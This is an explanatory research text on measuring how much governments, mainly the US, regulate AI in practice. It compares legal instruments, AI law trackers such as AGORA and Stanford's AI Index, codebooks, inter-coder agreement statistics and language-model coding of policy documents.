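# Measuring how much governments regulate AI in practice

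## What counts as regulating AI

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) when they constrain how people and companies build, sell, export or use it. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems and fines for breaking them. But a government without an AI statute can still decide who may buy an advanced chip, which models its own agencies may use, or whether a company may release a product. It can do this through export licenses, purchasing terms, agency rules or a letter to one company.

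This makes regulation hard to measure. Counting AI statutes will score such a government at zero, while counting every official document about AI will overstate regulation, because many of those documents oblige nobody to do anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which were risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Most of these governments cover similar topics but differ in what they can compel.

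Regulation on paper, or de jure regulation, is what published legal texts require. Regulation in practice, or de facto regulation, is the set of constraints that AI developers, sellers and users actually face, whether published or not. Either can be larger than the other, because a statute that nobody enforces adds only to regulation on paper, and a confidential order to a chipmaker adds only to regulation in practice.

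### The instruments of US regulation

An instrument is any single act by which a government steers AI. It has binding force if ignoring it brings a legal penalty or the loss of a contract or license. The table lists the main US instruments. Those from statute to guidance address the public or the whole government, and only the top three of these can bind. Contract clauses, license conditions and letters apply to one party at a time, and they can bind that party as strictly as a rule. The Federal Register is the government's daily journal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

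| Instrument | Who issues it | What ignoring it costs | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, or a state legislature | The penalty the statute sets | U.S. Code or state code |
| Executive order | The president | Binds agencies; reaches companies mostly through what agencies then do | Federal Register |
| Final rule | An agency, under power from Congress | Fines, and in some fields prosecution | Federal Register, then the Code of Federal Regulations |
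| Proposed rule | An agency | Nothing until the rule becomes final | Federal Register |
| Notice | An agency | Usually nothing | Federal Register |
| Guidance | An agency | Nothing in itself | Agency websites, sometimes the Federal Register |
| Contract clause | The agency that is buying | The contract | The contract, which may not be public |
| License condition | The licensing agency | The license, fines, prosecution | The license, confidential for exports |
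| Letter to one firm | Often the Bureau of Industry and Security | Nothing, or fines and prosecution, depending on the letter | Usually nowhere public |

US agencies can use only the powers Congress has given them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a government approval scheme for AI models would need new legislation, and they doubt that ordinary rulemaking could keep up with the technology. Agencies therefore rely on older laws, such as the Export Controls Act of 2018, which covers exports of every kind. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern abroad. Four in five of the governing bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define it. A search for laws that define the technology would miss most of the binding law, and a search limited to federal law would also miss state laws. The GW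 Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes federal efforts to deregulate and to override state AI laws, but finds that the laws of three states together still create a compliance regime comparable to the EU's.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 led to a requirement that developers report the computing power behind their largest models, so *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a classification of AI laws in five jurisdictions, treats the order as binding. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Executive orders are easy to count because the Code of Federal Regulations requires publication of every order in the numbered series, including those that take effect only against federal agencies, which the *Federal Register Act* does not require to be published.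 Other presidential documents, such as memoranda, are generally published only if the president submits them.

Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency making a rule normally publishes a proposal, takes and considers written comments, and publishes the final text with a short statement of its reasons, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The exceptions cover a great deal of AI policy. They include military and foreign affairs, contracts and grants, interpretations and policy statements, and rules affecting named persons whom the agency notifies directly. An agency can also skip the process for good cause. Export controls have a wider exemption. A section beside the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions for exports exempts most of that program from the comment process and from the usual route to court review.

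For example, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau released its controls on advanced chips on October 7, 2022 as an interim final rule, meaning that it imposed the restrictions first and took comments afterward. Anyone watching the Federal Register for proposed rules would have had no warning.

A document's heading in the Federal Register also doesn't show whether it is binding. The four headings are presidential documents, rules, proposed rules and notices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the heading for rules also covers general policy statements and agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. Notices cover everything else, including announcements of meetings.

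Instruments aimed at one company mostly do not appear in the Federal Register, because the legal duty to publish covers documents of "general applicability and legal effect", and an order to a single firm is not general. Their legal force varies, even when they come from the same office. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security describes several kinds of letters that warn exporters about risky customers. A "supplier list" letter, a "red flag" letter or a request under the bureau's Project Guardian asks a company to stop certain sales or check the buyer more closely, but compliance is voluntary. An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement, and according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks*, a recipient that goes ahead without the license risks administrative or criminal penalties. A tally that combined all these letters would mix voluntary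 requests with binding orders. Publication can also depend on the number of recipients. In the rules on internet-connected cars, the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Is-informed" notices* section lets the bureau notify firms individually or, for larger groups, through the Federal Register.

The U.S. Code allows the government to attach conditions to export licenses and to suspend or revoke them. Breaching a license is a violation, just as breaching a regulation is. By law, the application, the license and the decision are confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release serves the national interest. Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can obtain them, but ordinary researchers cannot. Contract clauses are a less clear case of regulation because a vendor can refuse the terms and give up the sale. How much a clause constrains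 a vendor therefore depends on how badly the vendor needs the government's business.

### Where a count of laws parts from practice

A count of laws can part from practice at four points. The example given for each is invented.

A government may regulate AI through unpublished documents. For example, the Commerce Department might write to one chipmaker that its newest processor needs a license for sale abroad, without making the letter public. Counts of regulations are then too low, by an amount outsiders cannot know. If the government later turns the letter into a published rule, as happened after letters to chip companies in 2022, the total is corrected but the recorded date is too late, because the restriction began with the letter.

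Some published government documents are not legally binding. If a health agency advises hospitals to test diagnostic software every year, a hospital that never does so faces no penalty. Researchers who work from the wording of documents are especially likely to mistake such advice for a binding rule. Schwab and colleagues found that definitions of general-purpose AI cluster in guidance and strategy papers, where precision has the least consequence, so the documents that read most like careful regulation often have no legal force. Guidance still belongs in the data because it can show companies how an agency will apply a binding law, and a cautious company may follow it for that reason.

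Some legally binding rules lead to no enforcement cases. For example, a state law fines campaigns for unlabeled AI-generated advertisements, but the state has opened no case in three years. Perhaps nobody checks, or perhaps every campaign labels its advertisements to avoid the fine. The number of enforcement cases alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Finally, an agency may apply an instrument without changing anyone's conduct. For example, inspectors might confirm each year that every AI developer has published a safety policy, when every developer had already done so before the law existed. This gap is the hardest to measure because it requires an estimate of what companies would have done anyway. Schwab and colleagues report an ongoing disagreement about how much the EU's rules change conduct. One view is that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and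 prepare fuller documentation only for Europe, so the law mainly changes paperwork. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. The legal text is consistent with both views, so deciding between them requires evidence of what developers do.

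Unpublished instruments make a count of laws too low as a measure of regulation in practice, and the other three gaps make it too high. No single correction therefore works for every country, and two governments with very different counts may constrain AI companies to about the same degree.

### The narrow and the broad definition

This section has so far used a narrow definition of regulation, under which a government regulates when it constrains private conduct. That definition is disputed. A broader one also includes subsidies, equity stakes, government purchasing and research funding, because these also steer what companies do.

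The dispute over what counts as regulation is older than AI. Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, read the most-cited articles on regulation in six fields, from law to sociology, and coded how each author used the word. Of the 101 articles, 98 percent associated regulation with binding standards and 60 percent explicitly included sanctions or rewards for compliance. There was least agreement on indirect tools such as taxes and subsidies, which 41 percent included, 4 percent excluded, and the rest left open. Only 14 percent of the articles defined regulation, so Koop and Lodge had to infer most authors' views from their examples. The sample also stops in 2014. The findings support a shared core meaning of public authorities setting binding standards for private business, but they don't show that scholars reject the wider sense.

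*Comparing Apples to Oranges* defines AI regulation narrowly, counting only binding government instruments, because a looser use of the label can mislead people. Britain's 2023 "pro-innovation approach" created no legal duties, yet both it and the EU's AI Act are called "AI regulation", and citizens who hear the label may trust products that no rule covers. The definition is hard to apply to proposed laws. Two of the five texts in the study, from Canada and Brazil, would have bound companies if enacted but had not become law.

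Chen (2026) argues for the broad view in *The Big AI State*, describing a US government that lowers the risk of building data centers and power plants, opens foreign markets for American AI, and buys stakes in firms along the supply chain. In Chen's view, calling this deregulation misses a large exercise of state power. Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, makes a related argument that also covers immigration controls and research funding. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025) summarizes an article by Maroussia Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca, who argue that the Biden and Trump administrations have both heavily shaped AI.

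The narrow definition suits comparisons between countries and estimates of what a company must do, since a coder can check who owes what duty and what happens on a breach. The broad one can detect when a government replaces a rule with a subsidy that gets the same result, which a narrow measure would record as a retreat. But the broad definition's boundary is loose. Koop and Lodge cite the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's complaint that the broadest usage, which takes in all social control, makes the study of regulation almost the same as the study of law, economics, political science and sociology.

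Adding the two kinds of activity into one total causes a worse problem. Chen discusses a 2025 executive order that directs agencies to find and create exemptions from environmental review for data centers. The order should lower the score on a narrow measure, because it lifts a constraint, but raise it on a broad measure, because the government is intervening in favor of an industry. In a combined total, the two changes cancel out and the order doesn't show up.

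The US government has its own definition, which matches neither camp's. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one. It counts memoranda, guidance and policy statements as regulations, whether or not they went through the usual procedure. It excludes regulations that concern national security or foreign affairs, which on its face leaves out export controls on chips. An official tally under this order could therefore show regulation shrinking in a year when the constraints on AI companies grew.

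The measures in the following sections count constraints on private conduct as regulation, and track subsidies, equity stakes, research funding and the volume of government purchasing separately. Some instruments combine support and constraints. A grant is support, but a term that bars the recipient from building a plant in a rival country is a constraint. Similarly, an agency's spending on AI models is a broader form of intervention, while the conditions a vendor must meet to receive that money count as regulation. Legal duties to disclose information also count because a company that withholds it breaks the law, although Koop and Lodge class disclosure requirements as indirect tools.

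## What existing AI law trackers include and leave out

Several organizations maintain trackers, which are searchable collections of AI laws and policies. Trackers save researchers the work of finding the documents, but their totals for the same country and year can differ widely, partly because they count different things. Suppose Congress passes a defense bill with six sections on AI. AGORA, a tracker run at Georgetown University, would store about six records, while Stanford University's AI Index would count one law. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who have counted AI requirements for Congress, would list each duty that the six sections place on agencies across the government, which might come to twenty.

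### AGORA

A law, regulation, standard or similar document qualifies for AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. AGORA stores the text of each document with a summary and topic tags.

AGORA covers only documents that directly address AI, so its staff leave out general laws that also apply to AI, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and tort law. They do this for practical reasons, since it is unclear where the set of such laws ends, and people can dispute whether any one of them applies. AGORA does include newer documents that apply an old law to AI. It therefore omits the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes federal guidance on how the act covers racially discriminatory AI. This is a problem for anyone measuring constraints,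 because AGORA counts the guidance but not the binding statute. If an agency withdrew its guidance, AGORA would show one fewer document in force, even though employers would still have the same duty.

Because of the word "substantively", the staff also leave out documents that mention AI only in passing or in text without legal effect. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues give two examples of such text: the findings that Congress writes into bills, and the explanations that agencies print in the Federal Register with new rules. AGORA's count is therefore lower than a plain word search would produce. Sometimes the exclusion loses relevant information. For example, an agency might explain only in the introductory text that a rule on medical devices covers diagnostic software, and AGORA would then have no record of the rule.

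AGORA's screening instructions can also raise the count, because a document doesn't need to contain the words "artificial intelligence" to qualify. Rules on machine learning, algorithmic decisions, self-driving vehicles and synthetic media can all be included, and a search for that phrase would miss some of them. A researcher therefore can't tell without checking the documents whether AGORA's total for a given year should be above or below that of a word search.

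AGORA normally makes one record per document, except when an act covers many subjects and has AI provisions scattered through it, as the annual defense authorization act does. AGORA's staff call these acts "packages" and divide them into separate records, usually one for each relevant section or subsection. This makes AI provisions easier to find in very long laws, but it also makes the count depend on how Congress groups provisions into acts. Six AI sections in a defense act become about six records, while the same six sections in a freestanding AI act would normally make one. The staff also split most documents into shorter segments for tagging and mark those that have no legal effect or nothing to do with AI. Counting the remaining segments would treat the two acts more alike, although segments vary in length and often follow the drafters' headings.

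AGORA's coverage is strongest for the US federal government. It aims to include all federal laws and regulations on AI proposed or enacted since 2020, and all executive orders on AI since then. It includes other agency documents only if they are of "major popular or scholarly interest". Most guidance falls into this last category, so researchers can use AGORA to study what prominent guidance requires, but not how much guidance agencies issue. Its staff collect state and foreign documents ad hoc, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns that these may not be comprehensive or representative. AGORA could therefore hold more documents from California than from Texas because its staff were more interested in California, and comparisons between the United States and China need the same caution.

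Changes in a tracker's coverage can also look like changes in policy. AGORA's staff plan to include all enacted state AI laws from some date forward. A chart of AGORA's state records by year will then jump at that date even if states pass laws at a constant rate.

Each record has a status of proposed, enacted or defunct, and a researcher who ignores that field will count bills that have no legal force. Two other fields show whether a document mainly governs the government or mainly governs everyone else. A document that covers both groups gets a "false" in the field for the private sector, so using that field to find rules for companies would drop a law that set the same testing duty for public and private hospitals. The field's name is also confusing, because the documentation calls it "Primarily applies to the public sector" but describes it as marking documents for the private sector or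 civil society.

The stated lag for federal documents in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is no more than a few months. The staff publish a record as soon as one person has judged that it belongs, and add tags later, which a second person reviews. A recent record may therefore have an unreviewed summary drafted by a language model, though the dataset flags these. Totals also change as the collection grows. The first full release came in October 2024, and the dataset had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026. A study that uses AGORA needs to name the version so that others can reproduce its numbers.

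### Stanford's AI Index

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its policy chapter counts national laws, state laws and US federal regulations, using a different method for each.

For national laws, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts acts that have passed. It lists 25 AI-related US laws from 2016 to 2025, the most in the G20 group of large economies, and 11 laws across the whole group in 2025. Unlike AGORA, it counts a large act with several AI provisions once. Stanford HAI cautions that this may understate the amount of policymaking, and that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

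Stanford HAI compiles its list in partnership with Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital policy. According to Stanford HAI, an AI agent searches a fixed set of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm" in the local language. A language model then classifies each text by document type and by whether it is AI legislation, and discards texts below a set level of relevance. In later passes, the model extracts details such as the bill number, which helps remove duplicates, and copies the passages that support its classification. Stanford's staff check the remaining laws. They can catch a law that doesn't belong on the list, but are unlikely to recover one that the model wrongly discarded.

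The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), used a simpler rule. Staff searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the laws of 114 countries and found 27 US laws from 2016 to 2024. The newer US total is two laws lower, although it covers one more year. Counts for some other countries changed much more. Russia's fell from 20 to 5 and China's from 4 to 1, while Japan's rose from 4 to 10. Stanford HAI notes that its numbers may differ between editions because the method changed. Combining the two series would make it look as if Russia had repealed most of its AI laws.

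The state figures are easy to misread because the report prints annual and cumulative totals close together. The figure of 150 state laws is for 2025 alone, compared with 131 for 2024 and 49 for 2023. But the map of individual states shows totals since 2016, so California's 62 laws include the 20 it passed in 2025. Adding up the maps confirms this, since the state figures sum to 416 in the 2026 edition and 265 in the 2025 edition, and the difference of 151 is within one law of the annual figure.

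Stanford HAI counts a state law if its final text contains "artificial intelligence". A note in the 2026 chapter presents this as the only test, but according to the appendix, staff also added laws from MultiState's tracker, even if they lacked the phrase. The phrase test admits laws that regulate very little. For example, a Massachusetts act among the 2024 laws that Stanford HAI highlights provides $1.26 billion for information technology, including $25 million for AI in state government. The count can also miss laws on "automated decisions" that never mention "artificial intelligence", unless MultiState lists them.

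A count of state AI laws doesn't distinguish laws that tighten constraints from laws that loosen them. In 2025 Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and Montana passed a "right to compute" act that limits how far the government may restrict the use of computing, including AI tools. Stanford HAI describes both as state AI legislation. Counting laws by year of passage also doesn't show when companies have to comply. Colorado's governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, so it counts toward that year, but the legislature later postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026.

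### The AI Index count of federal regulations

The staff count federal regulations by searching the Federal Register for "artificial intelligence". They found 25 for 2023, 59 for 2024 and 58 for 2025, which Stanford HAI describes as a steady pace after the sharp rise. Judging only by the 2024 and 2025 counts, little seems to have changed when the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration.

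In 2025, the Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58 regulations, mostly or entirely through presidential documents such as executive orders. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most, with 14, and the next two agencies issued seven each, so the Executive Office issued at most seven. If both editions credit documents to agencies in the same way, the rest of the government went from at least 52 regulations in 2024 to about 30 in 2025. Executive orders mostly bind agencies, so the two years are not equivalent even though their totals nearly match.

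Some of the 2025 documents also removed constraints. One executive order told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI if they conflicted with the new policy. Stanford HAI highlights this order among the regulations for 2025, along with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule on advanced chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The administration rescinded the framework in May 2025. A yearly count of documents counts both and subtracts nothing when a rule ends.

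The definition of a regulation is also loose. The 2025 edition describes regulations as detailed directives that executive authorities use to enforce legislation. Its examples for 2024 include an interpretive rule from the Federal Election Commission, which Stanford HAI describes as supplemental guidance, and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The appendix gives the search phrase but doesn't explain which types of Federal Register document qualify, or whether a mention in the explanatory text is enough. An outside researcher who ran the same search would have to guess which results to count to arrive at 59.

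The AI Index also comes out only once a year, and the 2026 edition stops at the end of 2025. It is useful for studying long trends, but not for companies or forecasters who need to know which rules apply this month.

### The IAPP and OECD.AI collections

The two main international trackers are the Global AI Law and Policy Tracker, run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), and the AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The IAPP arranges its tracker by jurisdiction, while the OECD's database lists individual policy initiatives, such as national strategies, funding programs and regulations. Both cover policy as well as law, so a country's number of entries is a poor guide to how many binding rules it has.

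Arnold and colleagues list both among the existing efforts to map AI governance. They write that, as a group, these sources tend to lack an explanation of which documents are included, where the editors look and how categories are defined, and that many seem to be updated irregularly or not at all. Arnold and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, have a rival product, and don't specify which faults apply to which collection. Even so, before using either collection for a count, a researcher should look up a few laws whose status is already known and check whether they appear, in what form and with what date. Unless the editors state how long they take to add laws, a missing law may be one they excluded or one they hadn't got to yet.

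Some trackers also draw on others. AGORA's screeners look for candidates in the IAPP and OECD collections, and Stanford HAI uses MultiState's tracker. As a result, two trackers may list the same law because one found it through the other, and they may also miss the same laws.

### State bill trackers

Trackers of state legislation usually follow bills from introduction onward, so they count more proposals than laws. CAID, which tracks state AI legislation, reports that Colorado legislators have introduced more than 108 AI-related bills since 2021 and that thirteen "core" AI laws have taken effect or been signed, or about one law for every eight bills.

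Stanford HAI counts 11 laws in Colorado from 2016 to 2025, a longer period than CAID's that ends slightly earlier. The totals are close, but CAID counts "core" AI laws, which someone has judged central to the subject, while Stanford HAI mainly counts laws that contain a particular phrase. The two lists could share nearly every law or only half of them, and the overlap can't be determined from the totals.

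The gap between bills and laws is much wider in Congress. The 2025 AI Index counted 221 AI-related bills proposed in 2024 and four passed. This gap also matters for AGORA, which is meant to include proposed federal laws as well as enacted ones. A bill count also rises when a sponsor reintroduces a failed bill in the next session. It is a reasonable measure of how much legislators want to do about AI, or want to appear to do, but a poor one of what companies must do.

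### Counting requirements instead of documents

An alternative is to count duties. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists 94 AI-related requirements that applied to federal agencies as of July 2025. They come from five laws, six executive orders and three memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The list includes only requirements that were current, meaning that something was still due or ongoing, and that applied across the government or had government-wide effects.

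Counting documents and counting requirements can give different results for the same event. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, more than GAO later found in all 14 documents combined. When President Trump revoked it, a count of documents in force fell by one. A count of new documents could have risen by one, since the revocation came in another executive order. A count of requirements would have fallen much further, though by fewer than 100 under GAO's rule, which excludes finished tasks and duties without government-wide effects.

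Counting requirements also avoids the problem of how to count AI laws passed as parts of larger acts, because the number of requirements is the same whether a tracker treats the larger act as one law or several. Three of the five laws that GAO examined were passed this way. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the Advancing American AI Act were in defense authorization acts, and the AI in Government Act was in an appropriations act.

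Requirements also vary in scope. GAO lists one requirement for the Executive Office of the President, and it covers eight activities, from research support to school education to international cooperation. But GAO counts creating an AI training program and updating it as two requirements. Someone else could divide the same texts into 80 or 150 requirements without making a mistake. Under the rule about current deliverables, a one-time task leaves the list once agencies finish it, so the total can fall because agencies did what the law required.

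The inventory mainly lists requirements the government places on its own agencies, such as appointing a chief AI officer or publishing a yearly list of their AI uses. A few affect companies indirectly, such as the requirement that contracts for large language models comply with the administration's "unbiased AI principles". The inventory excludes duties that fall directly on companies, such as the license requirements for chip exports. It was published two months after its cutoff date and is not regularly updated.

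### Three items under each rule

The table applies each inclusion rule to three items: a general anti-discrimination law that never mentions AI, an AI safety-testing bill that died in the legislature, and an unpublished Commerce Department letter that requires one chipmaker to get export licenses. The bill and the letter are invented. Only a search of the IAPP and OECD.AI collections would show whether they include items like the first two.

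| Tracker or count | Unit | General anti-discrimination law | Bill that never passed | Letter to one firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Document, with large mixed acts split up | Out, but guidance applying it to AI is in | In if federal and since 2020; a state bill only if staff collected it | Out |
| AI Index, national laws | Enacted law | Out | Out | Out |
| AI Index, state laws | Enacted law | Out, unless MultiState lists it | Out | Out |
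| AI Index, federal regulations | Federal Register document | Out, but a rule under it is in if it uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" | Out | Out |
| IAPP and OECD.AI | Entry chosen by the editors | Search needed | Search needed | Out |
| CAID | State bill | Out | In as a bill introduced, if it was a state bill | Out |
| GAO | Requirement on federal agencies | Out | Out | Out |

Of the three items, only the dead bill clearly qualifies for any tracker, and it is the only one with no binding force. An employer who uses hiring software can lose a lawsuit under the anti-discrimination law, and the letter binds the chipmaker. A researcher can remove the bill from AGORA's total by filtering by status, but has to collect general laws and single-company orders separately because no filter can add them.

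## How documents are turned into codes

Coders turn each document in a collection into data by answering a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether it covers health care or calls for testing. They follow a codebook with written instructions for each category. Researchers can then count the documents that share a feature without rereading them all. The codebook limits what anyone can measure with the collection, and the codebooks behind the largest AI collections mostly cover what a document is about, with much less on how tightly it constrains anyone.

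### One section through AGORA's pipeline

Suppose Congress passes a 300-page transportation act with one section on AI. The section requires companies that operate driverless trucks to have an outside auditor test the driving software every year, and to send the results to the Department of Transportation. A company that skips the test faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day. The requirement starts in 2028.

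An AGORA staff member finds the act and decides whether it qualifies, consulting colleagues in hard cases. Because the act is a package, they make a separate record for the AI section, with the official text and basic details such as the date of introduction.

An annotator then reads the whole section and decides, for each of 77 tags, whether it applies. The instructions tell annotators to use only the operative text (the part with legal effect), to stick to what it states or clearly implies, and to ignore anything unrelated to AI. A second annotator, called the validator, also reads the whole section and discusses any disagreements with the first. Cases they can't settle go to the project's leaders. Staff members act as annotator on some documents and validator on others, which reduces the effect of one person's habits. When the pair has resolved every issue, the record is complete, and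 a script adds it to the public dataset. Arnold and colleagues described this procedure in 2024, but the staff now publish records before tagging them.

The 77 tags fall into five groups. The last column of the table gives the tags that the truck section would probably receive.

| Group | What a tag in the group shows | Truck section |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | A feature of AI systems that makes harm more likely, such as bias | Safety |
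| Harms | A damaging result that the document aims to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | A method of dealing with AI, such as testing or disclosure | Evaluation, disclosure |
| Incentives for compliance | A reward or punishment, such as a subsidy or a fine | Fines |
| Application domains | A sector in which people use AI | Transportation |

As of May 2024, the median document had eight tags, and the number ranged from 0 to 43.

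The tags show which topics a text addresses, not how strict it is. For example, AGORA's definition of the evaluation tag covers both requiring and encouraging the testing of AI systems. If Congress changed "must" to "should" in the truck section and deleted the fine, the section would become advice but lose only one of its six tags. If Congress instead raised the fine to $1 million a day, no tag would change. Even the tags for incentives combine rewards and penalties. The tag for access to business opportunities applies whether a law gives compliant companies an advantage in winning contracts or bars noncompliant companies from doing business.

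### How often coders agree

Tags are useful for counting only if different coders would apply them to the same documents. This can be tested by having two people code the same documents and calculating how often they agree, but the test works badly for rare tags.

Suppose two coders look for criminal penalties in 100 documents. Each tags five, but only two of these are the same. They agree on these two and on the 92 that neither tagged, so their raw agreement is 94 percent. But together they tagged eight documents, and they agreed on only two of the eight. A third coder who never applied the tag, without reading any of the documents, would agree with the first coder on 95 documents.

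Researchers correct for this by subtracting the agreement they would expect from chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The common statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa assumes that each coder applies tags at random at their own usual rate. In the example, two such coders would both apply the tag 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both withhold it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.905. Guilford's g always sets chance agreement at one half. Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average rate at which the coders apply the tag, so it counts little of the agreement on a rare tag as luck.

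| Statistic | Chance agreement, two real coders | Score, two real coders | Score, first coder and the one who never applies the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Not used | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Guilford's g | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.095 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0 |

*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies a widely used scale for kappa to a similar problem. The scale labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". On this scale, the same two coders' agreement would be fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1.

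Kappa has the opposite weakness, because a single disagreement can lower it sharply. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a study of how people review AI agents' contributions to software, coders disagreed on only one case in one category and agreed on the other 95 percent. Kappa was still only 0.487, because nearly all the cases had the same label. Researchers whose tags rarely apply therefore often prefer AC1. The safest practice is to publish the underlying counts, such as "two of eight", along with any statistic.

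AGORA's own test of agreement used 21 documents. Arnold and colleagues gave each document to two separate pairs, each with an annotator and a validator, so the test compares finished records rather than individuals' first impressions. They report an average AC1 of 0.83, with individual tags ranging from 0.43 to 1, and an average Guilford's g of 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1. They describe the agreement as variable but generally substantial.

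These statistics are probably mislabeled. For a yes-or-no tag, AC1 can't be lower than Guilford's g, because AC1 never sets chance agreement above one half. The numbers fit if 91.4 is the raw percentage of agreement and 0.83 is Guilford's g, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 is 0.83. The low ends fit too, since 2 × 0.714 − 1 is 0.43. The true AC1 would then be higher than 0.83, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the average document in AGORA had only about ten tags. Agreement of 91.4 percent means the two pairs disagreed on between six and seven of the 77 tags for an average document. If the test documents were typical, roughly a third of the tags one pair applied were missing from the other pair's list, and kappa across all the tags would be about 0.6.

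This is good enough to show that evaluation is a more common topic than, say, consumer subsidies, but too imprecise to support claims about small year-to-year changes, especially for rare tags. A tag that belongs on 5 percent of documents would appear about once in a test of 21 documents.

### Coding by language model

Human coding is also slow. In July 2024, AGORA had 168 fully tagged documents and another 278 that had passed screening but were not yet fully tagged. Researchers now often give the codebook to a language model instead. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), the researchers gave a model a codebook and instructed it to use only the themes and codes listed there, with their exact wording. They ran all 49 policy documents through the model on one day and published its settings, which others would need to repeat the work.

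The largest project of this kind on AI policy comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which works with CSET, the Georgetown center behind AGORA. In a pilot, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, and used it to code more than 950 AGORA documents. The project has since passed 1,000. For each document, the model scores 24 risks and 14 economic sectors from 1 to 3, using this rubric:

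| Score | Risk | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | No mention | No mention |
| 2 (minimal) | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | A few sentences at most, with little on how to govern AI in the sector |
| 3 (good) | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more | Explicit measures, controls or obligations, typically several sentences |

The truck section would score 3 for transportation. A version that only recommended the tests could also score 3 if it described them in the same detail, because the score depends on detail and doesn't require legal force.

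CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which announced the pilot, names the winning model but gives no figure for its agreement with the reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says the team has evaluated the method for reliability, is still running a systematic validation study, and is using spot-checks to catch errors in the meantime. Even a perfect result on six documents would leave the rarer categories untested. The model later found risks from interactions among several AI systems in only 9 of 684 federal documents, so the pilot probably contained no example of that risk unless the team chose documents to include it.

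The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports systematic errors. The model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely contains governance-related language, and the Initiative advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. The worst errors were in the category "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI. The model had trouble distinguishing this risk from ordinary descriptions of oversight, and the Initiative concluded that it could not use the finding that governance failure was among the most covered risks.

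Stronger models may reduce such errors, but they can't fix a vague codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested newer models on political texts that human coders had already labeled. On one set of texts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an agreement of about 0.44 with the original coders, who averaged 0.45 with one another. On another, the models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while newly recruited human coders reached 0.46. The models did about as well as people or better, but agreement on the first set was low for both. When careful readers disagree that much, the categories or the texts are usually unclear, and a model that matches the human coders has the same problem.

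### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the MIT scores to compare what federal documents cover with what experts worry about. It analyzes 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents from AGORA whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

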